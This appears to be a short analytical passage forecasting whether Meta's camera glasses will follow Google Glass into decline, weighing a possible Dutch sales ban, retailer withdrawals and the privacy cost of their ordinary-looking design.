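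Unlike Glass, Meta's glasses could disappear from shops in some countries while demand remains high. A Dutch judge could halt sales, and other opticians could follow the chain that has stopped stocking them. But a ban in the Netherlands wouldn't end sales elsewhere, so a worldwide collapse like that of Glass looks unlikely in the next year or two. The glasses will more probably keep selling while a growing number of places refuse to let people wear them. Several quarters of falling sales, despite new models and adequate stock, would be a good reason to reconsider this forecast.

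Meta's glasses look ordinary, which is their best protection against the fate of Glass and also what bystanders most object to. Wearers don't feel ridiculous, and strangers don't stare. Several remedies that critics want, including brighter lights and cameras that stand out, would make wearers conspicuous again. If regulators required these changes, women would notice the camera more easily, but fewer people might want to be seen wearing the glasses.
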